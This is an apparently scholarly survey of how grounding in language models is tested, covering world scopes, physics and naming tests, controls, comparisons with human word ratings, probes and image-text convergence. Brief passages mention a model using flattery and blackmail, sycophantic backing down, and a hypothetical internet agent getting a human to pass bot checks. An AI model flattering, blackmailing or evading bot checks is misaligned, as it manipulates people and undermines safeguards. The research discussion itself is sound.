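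T3 has the opposite weakness. No machine is close to passing it, so it can't measure progress from one year to the next. Smaller tests can, but Harnad's complaint about toys applies to them, since there are always more ways to produce a fragment of human ability than to produce all of it. A high score on a small test is therefore evidence of grounding only to the extent that the tester has ruled out shortcuts.

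### The world scopes

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) offers a scale with more steps. It sorts language learners into five "world scopes" by what they have access to.

1. Small, carefully prepared collections of text.
2. The written internet.
3. Sights and sounds.
4. A body, real or simulated, with which to act.
5. Other people, whom the learner's words affect.

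Their example is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. At the second scope, a learner may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. A learner with sight may also see that they deform differently. One that has handled all three knows that the orange and the baseball have a similar weight and texture, and that the orange and the banana both have a peel and are good to eat. The fifth scope adds what a toddler learns by calling somebody "lame" and watching what happens.

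These examples won't stay useful as test questions for long. Bisk and colleagues printed the answer about the orange, so any model that trained on their paper could repeat it. Their rules for deciding which scope a learner has reached will stay useful longer. A learner is not in the third scope if it can succeed at its task without perception. It is not in the fourth if somebody could list all its possible actions and their consequences, which excludes learners in many simulated worlds. It is not in the fifth unless its goals require cooperation with a person. By the first of these rules, a model that has trained on millions of photographs is still in the second scope for any task it can do without perception.

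Bisk and colleagues may be wrong to treat each scope as containing the one before. The internet agent that Ma and Narayanan imagine has no eyes or body, but it would meet the rule for the fifth scope because it needs a human helper to get past the checks that keep bots out.

### Five tests

**Naming and using a new object.** In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of 90 objects and gave each an invented name. Some objects were ordinary, such as a chair renamed "blomwich", some were hybrids, such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and some resembled nothing real. The researchers showed a model the original and an altered version, and asked it to rate from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. Thirty people rated a subset of the same pairs.

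A model makes progress on this test if it keeps using the name when the texture changes and, when the shape changes, stops using it at about the point where people do. Repeating a word that has just appeared in the conversation doesn't count, so Tür and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the object's ordinary name. Their models applied the new names more broadly than people did. The test covers only naming, and a full version would also include questions about what the object might be for and where to hold it.

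One sign of progress would be a model that correctly predicts the result of an action that no text describes. Bisk and colleagues ask whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee, and they expected a system that had only watched video to fail. Nobody can search all text to confirm that an event is missing from it, so the tester has to construct the event, for example by picking objects at random from a cupboard and stacking them. The model would need to be right even where the usual rule of thumb gives the wrong answer, because it could get most cases right just by assuming that tall stacks fall.

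One sign of progress would be a robot that can act on a word its system learned only from pictures. For example, a system could be taught the made-up word "blomwich" from photographs, and a robot running on it could then be asked to put the blomwich in the drawer. The robot should pick it out from similar objects on the first attempt, without ever having handled one. Success would mean little if the blomwich were the only thing on the table, or if the robot had already practised with it.

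Tests of grounding should also include new combinations of known words. In *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2025) tested an agent in a small simulated grid world. The agent interpreted each word accurately but failed a command that used a withheld combination of familiar words. It would have got the right result by putting its own interpretations together by the ordinary rule. A robot that has learned about red mugs and blue bowls should therefore be tested on a red bowl.

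**Systems would correct their descriptions when the world contradicts them.** If a system says that a mug is on the shelf and its camera then shows the mug in pieces on the floor, it should change the description and anything that follows from it, for instance by no longer offering to fetch the mug. Giving way whenever a user objects is not progress, because a model that raters have rewarded for agreeable answers may back down whether it was right or wrong. To test for this, the user should object to a correct description in half the trials.

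An easier version asks about an image that was never attached. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports trying this on several models. Given four options for what was visible, GPT-5 chose "a person's arm", and another model answered "Red and white striped wall", which was not one of the options.

Children learn a language from millions of words, while large models train on billions or even trillions (*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, 2025). Progress would mean a system that matches a child's score after learning from about as much data as a child, counting all the data that went into the system.

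In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), a model trained on 2,441 hours of children's video matched words to pictures 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. At twelve waking hours a day, the video covers about 200 days of one child's life. But the part of the model that processes images had already trained on other pictures. The result therefore shows that attaching words to existing visual categories takes little data, but not how much data it takes to learn the categories. Unlike the other four tests, this one measures how much data a learner needs. A learner that needs a thousand times more data than a child may end up with words that are just as well connected to things. Needing more data matters more for how fast systems improve in areas where data is scarce, such as handling objects.

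### Controls

The simplest control is to run the model without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, reports such a run with three attempts at each task. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Many of the questions have two possible answers, and random guessing gets such a question right on all three attempts one time in eight, so most of these passes look like luck. One question was whether a musician could reach out and touch the director without standing up, and the model correctly answered that the director was too far away. Another was what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the mention of mud and rescue workers more or less gives away that it was a flood.

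The result of a blind control also depends on how the tester runs it. *MIRAGE* (2026) withheld the images from GPT-5.1 and either asked the questions as if the images were there or told the model that it had no image and should guess. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. A tester who only tells the model to guess will therefore underestimate how much of a score comes from the wording of the questions.

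The blind run catches questions that a model can answer from their wording, but a question may also have been in the model's training data. To avoid this, the tester writes new questions after the developers have finished collecting that data, and keeps them off the internet. This prevents the model from recalling the exact question, but it may still recall older ones with the same structure.

Changing the physical conditions is a better way to detect memorised answers. If a model correctly predicts how a ball will roll off a sloping table, researchers can tilt the table the other way or move the scene to the Moon. A memorised answer will stay the same when it should change.

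The last control is to alter an internal pattern and see whether the answer changes to match, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello network. Quigley and Maynard include a similar comparison in their audit. They measure success with a mechanism switched on and off, using cases in which incidental cues are no longer correlated with the right answer. A gentler method changes only the network's input. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model assigns the right word a higher probability when the matching thing is in its surroundings than when a different thing is.

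### A phone on a table

Suppose a tester asks a text-only model, "A phone is lying on a table. I push the table half a metre to the left. What happens to the phone?" The model answers that the phone moves with the table. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a similar example of something he predicted models could never learn from text.

Without controls, the answer refutes the claim that a text-only model could not give it, but shows very little about how the model arrived at it. People have discussed the example online, so the model's training data may include the answer. There are also only two likely answers, and one of them sounds much more natural.

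Changing the conditions makes the question harder. The phone stays in place on the table only if friction can speed it up as fast as the table. Friction can supply a force of at most μmg, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip, m is the phone's mass and g is the strength of gravity. Speeding the phone up at a rate a takes a force of ma. The mass cancels, and the phone keeps up as long as

a ≤ μg.

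With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a phone on Earth slips if the surface under it accelerates faster than about 2.9 metres per second per second. A gentle push at 2 carries the phone along, but a sudden jerk at 10 makes it slide. On the Moon the limit is about 0.5, so the gentle push would also make it slip. The phone's mass doesn't affect the limit.

A model that gets all these variations right, including the irrelevant one about weight, isn't repeating a memorised sentence about phones. It may still be applying a formula from a physics textbook. That is a real ability learned from text, but it isn't evidence that the model can recognise a slippery surface by sight.

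One way to test grounding is to show a multimodal model pairs of video clips that stop just before someone pushes a phone. The phone has a rubber case in one clip and lies on a polished tray in the other. The push and the wording of the question are the same for both clips, but the right answers are opposite. A model that can't see the clips can't tell the two apart, so on average it will get half the answers right, however much it has read. A model that was guessing would answer correctly on twenty out of twenty new clips about once in a million runs.

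Researchers could then look for the pattern that encodes contact between the phone and the table, and change it to what it would be if the phone were hanging from a string just above the table. If the model now predicts that the table will slide out from under the phone, it was using that pattern. They should also change the pattern for something irrelevant, such as the phone's colour, and check that the prediction stays the same. If it doesn't, the first result may only mean that they damaged the network.

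A model that passed all of this would have an internal record of the scene that depended on what was in front of the camera, and it would use that record to predict. It might still knock the phone off if it had to push the table itself. It also would not have met Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition for reference, that a state must have a history that gave it its function. Quigley and Maynard likewise separate what a mechanism does from how it came to have that function. In their grid world, they found evidence that a mechanism contributed to the agent's success, but they couldn't establish that training had kept it for that reason.

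### A benchmark that cannot settle the question

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 language models, one of them a compressed copy of another, on both problems. The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969, is roughly how a system can work out which facts matter to what it is doing without checking them all. Oka gave the models no worked examples ("zero-shot") and ran each prompt five times.

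The grounding prompt describes an unknown object, a "kluben", as warm, soft, elastic and able to absorb light. The model has to make up a story about it, say which inner traits its warmth and elasticity would reflect if it had emotions, and explain how its warmth relates to its ability to absorb light. ChatGPT 4o scored the answers out of 60 on criteria that included creativity, coherence and style. OpenAI's o3 averaged 56.6.

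Klubens don't exist, so no observation could show that any of these answers is wrong. The invented name prevents a model from recalling facts about klubens, but "warm", "soft" and "absorbs light" are ordinary words, and plenty of text explains that things that absorb light warm up. The prompt includes no image that could be removed and requires no prediction that could fail under changed conditions. It tests how well a model can elaborate on a description, which a text-only model should be good at under any theory of grounding.

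The scores fit this reading. The small model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 50.2, ahead of Anthropic's much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 48.4. An even smaller version scored 6, 49, 0, 45 and 6 in its five attempts, partly because it sometimes gave no answer. The grader was also one of the models tested, and gave itself 53.4.

In the frame prompt, the model is a city guide who must direct a visitor to the library. It must sort ten facts, including mimosa in bloom, train delays and a building that might collapse, and it later learns that a path has closed. This is closer to a real test, because the mimosa plainly doesn't matter to the route and the closed path might. But the prompt includes no map, so nobody can check whether a proposed route works.

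Oka acknowledges that a single automated grader needs checking against people, and that the scenarios don't simulate real tasks. Human graders would remove the conflict of interest, but they couldn't check the answers against a real kluben either. A better test would use a real object that the models had never come across. The tester would photograph it beside three others, ask which would be warmest after ten minutes under a lamp, and then put them under the lamp to check the answer.

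## Comparing text-trained models with people

Psychologists have collected ratings of words such as "flower", "knife" and "justice" from thousands of people, and researchers can ask a model the same questions. These studies can show where a model's answers differ from people's. They are much worse at showing why, because they test finished models without changing how they were trained.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

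*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with two sets of human norms on about 4,442 English words. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is, which don't ask about any particular sense. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five body parts.

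The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They received nearly the same instructions as the human raters, with one change. When the Lancaster questions asked how strongly "you" experience a thing, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it instead.

The models agreed with people most on the non-sensorimotor scales, less on the sensory ones and least on the motor ones. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, a model agreed with an individual person about as well as another person would. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. GPT-4 produced all six sensory and motor matches.

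Comparing ratings one scale at a time misses how words relate to one another. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is much more like noodles than like roses. Xu, Peng and colleagues therefore also used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which compares how two raters relate a set of words to one another, rather than comparing their ratings directly.

1. Write each word as a list of one person's ratings, such as its scores for smell and taste.
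2. Calculate the distance between the lists for every pair of words.
3. Do the same with the model's ratings.
4. Rank the pairs from closest to furthest for each rater, and measure how well the two rankings agree. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Suppose a person gives pasta 2 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 2 and 4, and roses 5 and 0. The distance from pasta to noodles is 1, from noodles to roses 5, and from pasta to roses about 5.8. A model gives pasta 4 and 3, noodles 4 and 2, and roses 5 and 0, which makes the distances 1, 2.2 and 3.2. Four of the six ratings differ, but the order of the pairs by distance is the same, so the similarity is 1. Under RSA, a model can use the scale differently from a person without scoring lower, but it does score lower if it places noodles nearer to roses than to pasta.

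The RSA results differ between the two companies' models. For OpenAI's models, similarity to people was only slightly lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but fell sharply on the motor scales. For Google's models, it was far lower on both the sensory and motor scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, with no reliable difference between sensory and motor. The steady decline from one domain to the next is therefore partly a result of looking at the four models together, though all four are weak on bodily action.

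Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for that weakness. People may write less about how they move than about what they see, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The study can't show which is right. More text about movement would help if the first is right but would do little if the second is.

### Whether pictures made the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared these models to look for an effect of images. They first measured how closely people's ratings on each of the 18 scales followed their ratings for vision. Ratings of how easy a thing is to imagine follow vision ratings closely, for instance, while taste ratings hardly follow them at all. The researchers then measured how much better each company's model with images agreed with people than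 its text-only model did. The improvement was larger on scales closer to vision, and this closeness accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's models and 26% between Google's.

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, which weakens this comparison. It is a later and generally stronger model, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained either one. Some scales also left little room for improvement. GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings already had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, and GPT-4's reached 0.93. The researchers call the analysis a pilot and say they could not isolate the effect of images.

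Two other results weaken the case that images explain GPT-4's performance. Xu, Peng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, an open model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as further evidence that language models struggle with sensory and motor features, but it also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without pictures. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that does accept images. Its RSA similarity to the Lancaster Norms was only 0.192, and it did worst on vision, where its ratings correlated −0.08 with people's. The model's size and the way it was tested may explain some of this, since GPT-4o-mini rated one word at a time and the earlier models rated lists. To find out what images contribute, researchers need to compare models that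 differ only in whether they were trained on images.

Wu and colleagues then tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words. On 1,572 words not used in tuning, its similarity to people rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Tuning it on Dutch words, using only sensory ratings, also improved its arrangement of English words on the motor scales, from 0.105 to 0.345. Tuning it on multiple-choice questions about perception barely improved its ratings.

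The researchers conclude that tuning on a modest number of human ratings can narrow the "embodiment gap" without expensive training on images. The new data contained no images, sounds or touch, only numbers that people had assigned to words. Since the tuned model did well on words outside the tuning set, much of the information it needed must already have been in the model before tuning. A model that has the relevant information can therefore score poorly because it uses the rating scale badly.

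A high score doesn't show that a model has contact with the world either. Someone born without a sense of smell could learn which words other people rate as smelly and then rate new words quite accurately. The ratings test what a model can work out about human experience. The models may also have memorized some of the Glasgow and Lancaster ratings, which were public before OpenAI released these models, though memorization can't explain the low scores.

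### What comes to mind when nobody asks

A rating question specifies which aspect of a word the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without that cue, using a task that psychologists had already given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, the model had to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

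An automated coder sorted each answer into one of four categories: the senses and movement, emotion and other internal states, social life, or plain verbal association. This gave every word a profile, such as half emotion and half social. The researchers measured how well the models' profiles matched people's across all the words. The best model reached a correlation of 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words and a different set of categories, gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

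The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less often. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people, but for different words. Larger models did no better, and models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The human figure of 0.97 is the agreement between the averages of two groups, so a single person would be unlikely to score that high. A model answering ten times is also not quite equivalent to a group of ten people. These differences can't explain why models from rival companies all skew in the same direction. The automated coder doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the average correlation changed by about 0.014 when the researchers recoded three models' answers by hand.

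*The Grounding Gap* attributes the excess of verbal associations to training models to predict words from other words. Another possible cause is the tuning that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, which may favour dictionary-like answers. The experiments don't separate these two causes.

When the researchers instead asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste, emotion and morality, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with a human figure of 0.89, and larger models did better. The models could give much of the information when asked for it, but they didn't produce it in the same places as people when left to choose.

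The researchers also examined the internal activity of two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split this activity into many separate patterns, few of which are active at once. People can often work out what such a pattern responds to. For most scales, the best-matching pattern had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. These included sensory scales on which the model's own ratings were poor, so the model seems to have contained more information about the senses than its answers showed. However, choosing the best match from many candidates somewhat inflates these correlations, and some of the patterns also responded to words outside their category.

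To check that the patterns do roughly what their labels suggest, the researchers held one pattern at a time at a high value while the smaller model listed properties. Raising the social pattern increased social answers by 14.7%, and raising the sensory one increased answers about the senses and movement by 5.3%. This check is not conclusive, because it overrides the model's usual behaviour.

### Concepts from text prediction

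The most optimistic result of this kind comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They studied models trained only to predict text, with no later tuning on human feedback, and focused on Meta's LLaMA3-70B. They gave it descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word each one described. After 24 examples, it gave the exact word 89% of the time.

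The researchers studied the internal representation that the model formed from the description just before it answered. They treated this as the model's concept of the thing, because a description avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat". They then compared the arrangement of these concepts with several kinds of human data.

- People had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's concepts predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and people's own inconsistency limits any prediction to about 68%.
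- The concepts sorted objects into human categories such as animals and food with 91% accuracy.
- Across 52 combinations of category and feature, such as animals by speed, 48 correlated above 0.5 with human ratings.
- The concepts predicted part of the brain activity of people looking at photographs of the objects, best in the areas that respond to categories such as faces and places.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language, without contact with the world. This fits fairly well with what Xu, Peng and colleagues found, although the two results sound contradictory. Similarity between objects depends on what they are for, where people find them and what they are made of, and people write about all of that. Asking how strongly people experience an object with their hands isolates what they write about least. On the odd-one-out task, the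 text-only concepts did worst where people had chosen mainly by colour or texture. They also differed most from a human-derived arrangement of the same objects in colour, followed by texture and shape.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in people blind from birth, who work out much of this knowledge by inference and whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people. This doesn't mean they lack general intelligence, so a similar gap can't by itself show that an AI system lacks it. But blind people have other senses and a body, which a text-only model doesn't have.

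The researchers also warn that a model may not use these concepts when it writes ordinary text. That would help explain why *The Grounding Gap* found much less agreement in free answers than in ratings.

### Colours, maps and calendars

Before these comparisons, researchers had looked for particular features of the world inside language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that models learn some of the structure of colour from text, in that words for similar-looking colours tend to have similar representations. Patel and Pavlick (2022) used RGB codes to test whether a model could use such a structure after seeing a few examples.

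Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did something similar for place and time. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and historical figures, and recorded the internal representation of each name. They then fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts a fact about the world from that representation. To predict a latitude, for example, the probe calculates

latitude = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

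where the h's are the numbers inside the model for that name, and the researchers choose the w's and b to fit places whose latitude they know. They then test the formula on places that they left out. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For places, the Llama-2 models reached 0.88 to 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations basic ingredients of a world model, and took them as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics.

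Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with *static word embeddings*, which few people would call a model of the world. They give each word a single fixed list of numbers, calculated from which other words appear near it in a large collection of text. For names of several words, he averaged the lists. The same kind of probe, applied to these lists, predicted the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and the years historical figures died with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

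Llama-2 did much better, but mostly because it put more places in the right country and more people in the right century. Knowing only that a town is in France is enough to predict its latitude to within about five degrees. Every method was poor at ordering items within a country or century, which is what a map or timeline would add. Much of Llama-2's remaining advantage came from working out which person or place a name refers to. When Barenholtz used fixed lists calculated for individual Wikipedia articles, they matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on year of death, but only the smaller Pythia-2.8B on coordinates.

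Statistics of word use can contain surprisingly orderly structure. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the names of the months form a circle inside language models. Write P(i) for how often month i appears in text and P(i, j) for how often months i and j appear near each other. To a good approximation,

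P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d),

where d is the number of months between them and C is larger when d is smaller. January thus goes with February about as strongly as July goes with August. Karkada and colleagues prove that a word embedding that learns from such statistics places month number t at

(a·cos(2πt/12), a·sin(2πt/12)),

plus smaller terms of the same form that go round the circle faster. Each month is a twelfth of a turn from the next, and April ends up opposite October. The circle survives even if the researchers delete every sentence that contains two months, because many other words vary with the season too.

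The circle needs only counts of words that occur together, but it still reflects the world, because those counts follow the pattern of the year. People write about snow in January and harvests in autumn, and the text preserves that order. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, this is a causal chain from the world to the model, and it may explain why models can learn as much as they do from text. The circle can't show that a model has constructed anything beyond those associations.

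The same problem affects newer results. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes methods that order texts by date using only a model's representations, with no dated examples. On a collection of Conservative speeches, one model's ordering had a Kendall's τ of 0.87 with the true order, so it put roughly 93 of every 100 pairs of items the right way round. The paper presents this as evidence of grounded information about the world but also names changes in grammar as a possible explanation, since a model could date a speech by its style without representing history.

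### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe lets a researcher extract information from a model, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. An analyst could probably infer the weather from a supermarket's receipts, because people buy umbrellas in the rain and ice cream in the heat, but the tills don't use the weather to add up a bill. Likewise, a probe may find a latitude in a language model's representation of "Lisbon" that plays no part in any of the model's answers about Lisbon.

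Comparing a probe's score with a simpler baseline, as Barenholtz did, shows how much of the score depends on the language model. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the model, as they did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Karkada and colleagues cite work reporting that a language model arranges numbers along a curve and uses that curve to count up and down. Barenholtz cites a study in which representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affected how often it used flattery and blackmail. He doesn't extend his criticism to these results because his baseline can't test them.

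When researchers push a pattern far beyond its normal range, as with the social pattern in Gemma, they show that it *can* affect the output, but not that it does so in ordinary use. For stronger evidence, they can set the pattern to a value it would take in a different situation, such as the value for Oslo when the text says Lisbon, and check that the model's answers about climate and distance change while its answers about the Portuguese language don't.

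### Whether text and image models converge

If models that learn only from text end up organising the world as image models do, it may not matter much which kind of data a developer uses. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that models converge in this way as they grow, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each item, they found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was stronger. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the idea and reports that the shared structure reflects subtle distinctions in human judgment.

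Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the test was too easy. In the original set of 1,024 items, an image model and a language model shared on average about 1.35 of their ten closest matches, compared with 0.1 by chance. With so few items, two models can agree because the set contains only one other car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, each model found better matches, but the two kinds of model agreed less. For example, an image model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The average overlap fell to 0.08 out of ten, which is still far above chance for so large a collection. Pairs of image models, or of language models, still shared between 3.5 and 6.2.

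The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared each item's nearest 1% of the collection, or 150,000 of 15 million items. Text and image models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. In a representational similarity analysis (RSA) of photographs with captions, agreement between text and image models was only 51% to 58% of that between two image models. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

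Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, still found partial support for the trend. With detailed captions written by people, language models (including recent ones) that scored higher on a test of general knowledge overlapped more with an image model (r = 0.66). The correlation was weaker with the noisier Wikipedia captions (r = 0.46). Scores on school mathematics showed no significant relation to overlap, which makes sense if the overlap reflects shared knowledge about things.

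Their reply doesn't address the objection about detail. Herbst and colleagues also compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, about a hundredth of the collection, and Koepke and colleagues agree that there is overlap at that scale. Even there, text and image models shared just over three of the ten neighbours on the best datasets, while two models of the same kind shared about five.

One of their results also shows that overlap is a poor measure of the ability to connect words with pictures. Some pairs of separately trained text and image models scored higher on overlap than CLIP, which can pick the right caption for a photograph. A text-only model with a high score can't do that until somebody connects it to an image model. The overlap therefore shows at most that the two may be easy to connect, not that the text model has sensorimotor grounding.

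*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) trained separately on text and images learn the same representation, up to a rotation. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting the internal representation of one view of something from another view of it. The proof assumes that the text and images depict the same world, and that the paired views in each kind of training data relate the same states of that world. Ordinary language models aren't trained this way, which may be why they match image models only partly. The paper reports that a text network with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size.

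A different way of learning from text got closer to vision with far less computing, so it is risky to infer the limits of text from the limits of next-word prediction. The theorem still depends on the two kinds of data depicting the same states of the world. A caption that says "a red car" leaves out the exact shade, the pose and the reflections on the bonnet, and no way of learning can recover those details from the caption.

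## Training experiments that add sight or sound

Comparisons of finished models did not settle what images contribute. Researchers can come closer to an answer by training two models that are as alike as possible, giving images to only one, and comparing the results.

Training a model on images as well as text could help it in two ways. It might learn to connect words to what is in a picture, which a text-only model can't do at all. It might also know more about the world even when nobody shows it a picture. People who say that intelligence needs perception usually expect the second benefit too, but it is much harder to find.

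### How a model links a word to its surroundings

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* examines how the link between a thing and its name forms during training. Ordinary text makes this hard to study because, if a scene description mentions a book and a child then says "book", a model can predict the child's word by repeating the earlier one.

To prevent this, the researchers used CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children that includes notes on what was happening, for example that a child took a book from her mother. They gave every word two separate code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech. Initially, the model treated "book" in a note and "book" in speech as no more related than "book" and "giraffe", so it had to learn any connection between the two uses of "book".

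The researchers trained networks from scratch to predict the next word, repeating each run five times from different random starting points. They then tested 100 common nouns. In one test item, the note reports that the child asked for a new book, and the child's remark begins "I love this". The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the spoken word "book". They also replaced the book in the note with a toy, or with one of the other 98 nouns, and recorded the probability again. The score for a word is the average of

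log [P("book" | a book in the note) ÷ P("book" | something else in the note)].

If the model gives "book" a 5% chance after a note about a book and a 1% chance after a note about a toy, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If the notes don't change the model's predictions, the score is 0.

The score rose steadily during training in Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. How often the two versions of a word appear close together can't fully explain this rise. Those counts became better at predicting each word's score early in training and then worse, while the scores kept rising. A subtler statistical pattern could explain it, since statistical patterns were all the model had to learn from.

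The main Transformer here had twelve layers, which process text in sequence. The noted word's influence on the spoken word was weak early in training and later became strongest in layers 7 to 9. *Attention heads*, components that copy information from some earlier words to the current position, carry this influence in two stages.

1. *Gather heads*, mostly in layers 3 and 4, collect information from nearby words at the position of the noted word.
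2. *Aggregate heads*, mostly in layers 7 and 8, carry information from there to the position where the model is about to predict the spoken word.

To check the heads' role, the researchers switched them off. Without the roughly seven aggregate heads, the average surprisal of the right word (minus the logarithm of its probability) rose from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the probability. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. Switching off the gather heads also did no harm, perhaps because the test sentences were so simple that there was little to gather. The link is real but modest, because even with every head on, the model typically gave the right word a probability below 1% (if the logarithms are natural, as is usual).

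Mamba-2, a *state-space model*, also learned the link. It reads text in order and updates a running internal state instead of looking back at every earlier word. An LSTM, an older kind of network that also reads in order, hardly learned the link at all. The researchers attribute this to the LSTM's memory, which compresses everything it has read into its running state and can't look up an earlier item by its content, so the book in the note is largely lost by the time the model needs it. Mamba-2 compresses its input too, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. Mamba-2 may do better partly because its calculations are mathematically close to attention, which would make looking things up easier.

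The researchers then replaced the notes with photographs. A separate network, trained only on images, converted each photograph into a set of codes. The language model read these codes before a dialogue about the picture. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over the object. The link formed again, though more weakly, and again depended on a small number of heads. Switching off about 13 of them raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

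Whether any of this is grounding in the world depends on the version. In the text version, a person saw the book and typed the word, and the model learned that one code predicts another. The researchers say this can be seen as a study of *symbol binding*, or how symbols connect to one another. It falls short of Harnad's standard. The photograph version comes closer, because the codes depend on how the object looked to a camera and not on any text. This gives the model at least a causal link from a thing to its name. But the model still can't pick up the book or find out that the photograph is out of date.

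### Learning words from a child's camera

Children don't get neatly captioned photographs, so some researchers have trained models on what a child sees and hears. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child. It learned to match frames with the accompanying speech, as CLIP learned to match photographs with captions. The model picked up associations between words and objects, which suggested that some word learning needs neither enormous data nor built-in knowledge of language. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) credit the work with pioneering the approach but still question how robust and general such learning is.

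Their own experiment is much larger. It uses BabyView, 863 hours of video from 31 children between 6 and 30 months old. They first measured how closely the speech in each collection matches the pictures. An off-the-shelf matching model scored each frame against the words spoken at that moment and against words from random other moments. The measure runs from 0, when the two sets of scores look alike and the words are unrelated to the picture, to 1, when the sets don't overlap at all. Captioned photographs scored 0.916 and instructional videos 0.193, but the children's videos scored 0.012. A parent who says "do you want your shoes?" is often looking for the shoes while the child looks at the dog. The matching model learned from web captions and may miss some of the connection, but a second model, trained on video as well, gave the children's videos only 0.059.

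Lin and colleagues then trained the same two kinds of network on each collection, keeping the amounts of data similar, and tested them on about 3,700 two-choice questions. Each model's questions used only words from its own training data.

| Training data | Matching network (CLIP+) | Captioning network (LLaVA) |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
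| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Since guessing would give 50%, the models learned almost nothing from the children's videos. To check that the results from the photograph collection depended on the match between words and pictures, the researchers randomly reassigned some of the captions without changing the images or sentences. The matching network scored 65.9% with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three-quarters and 48.8% with all of them.

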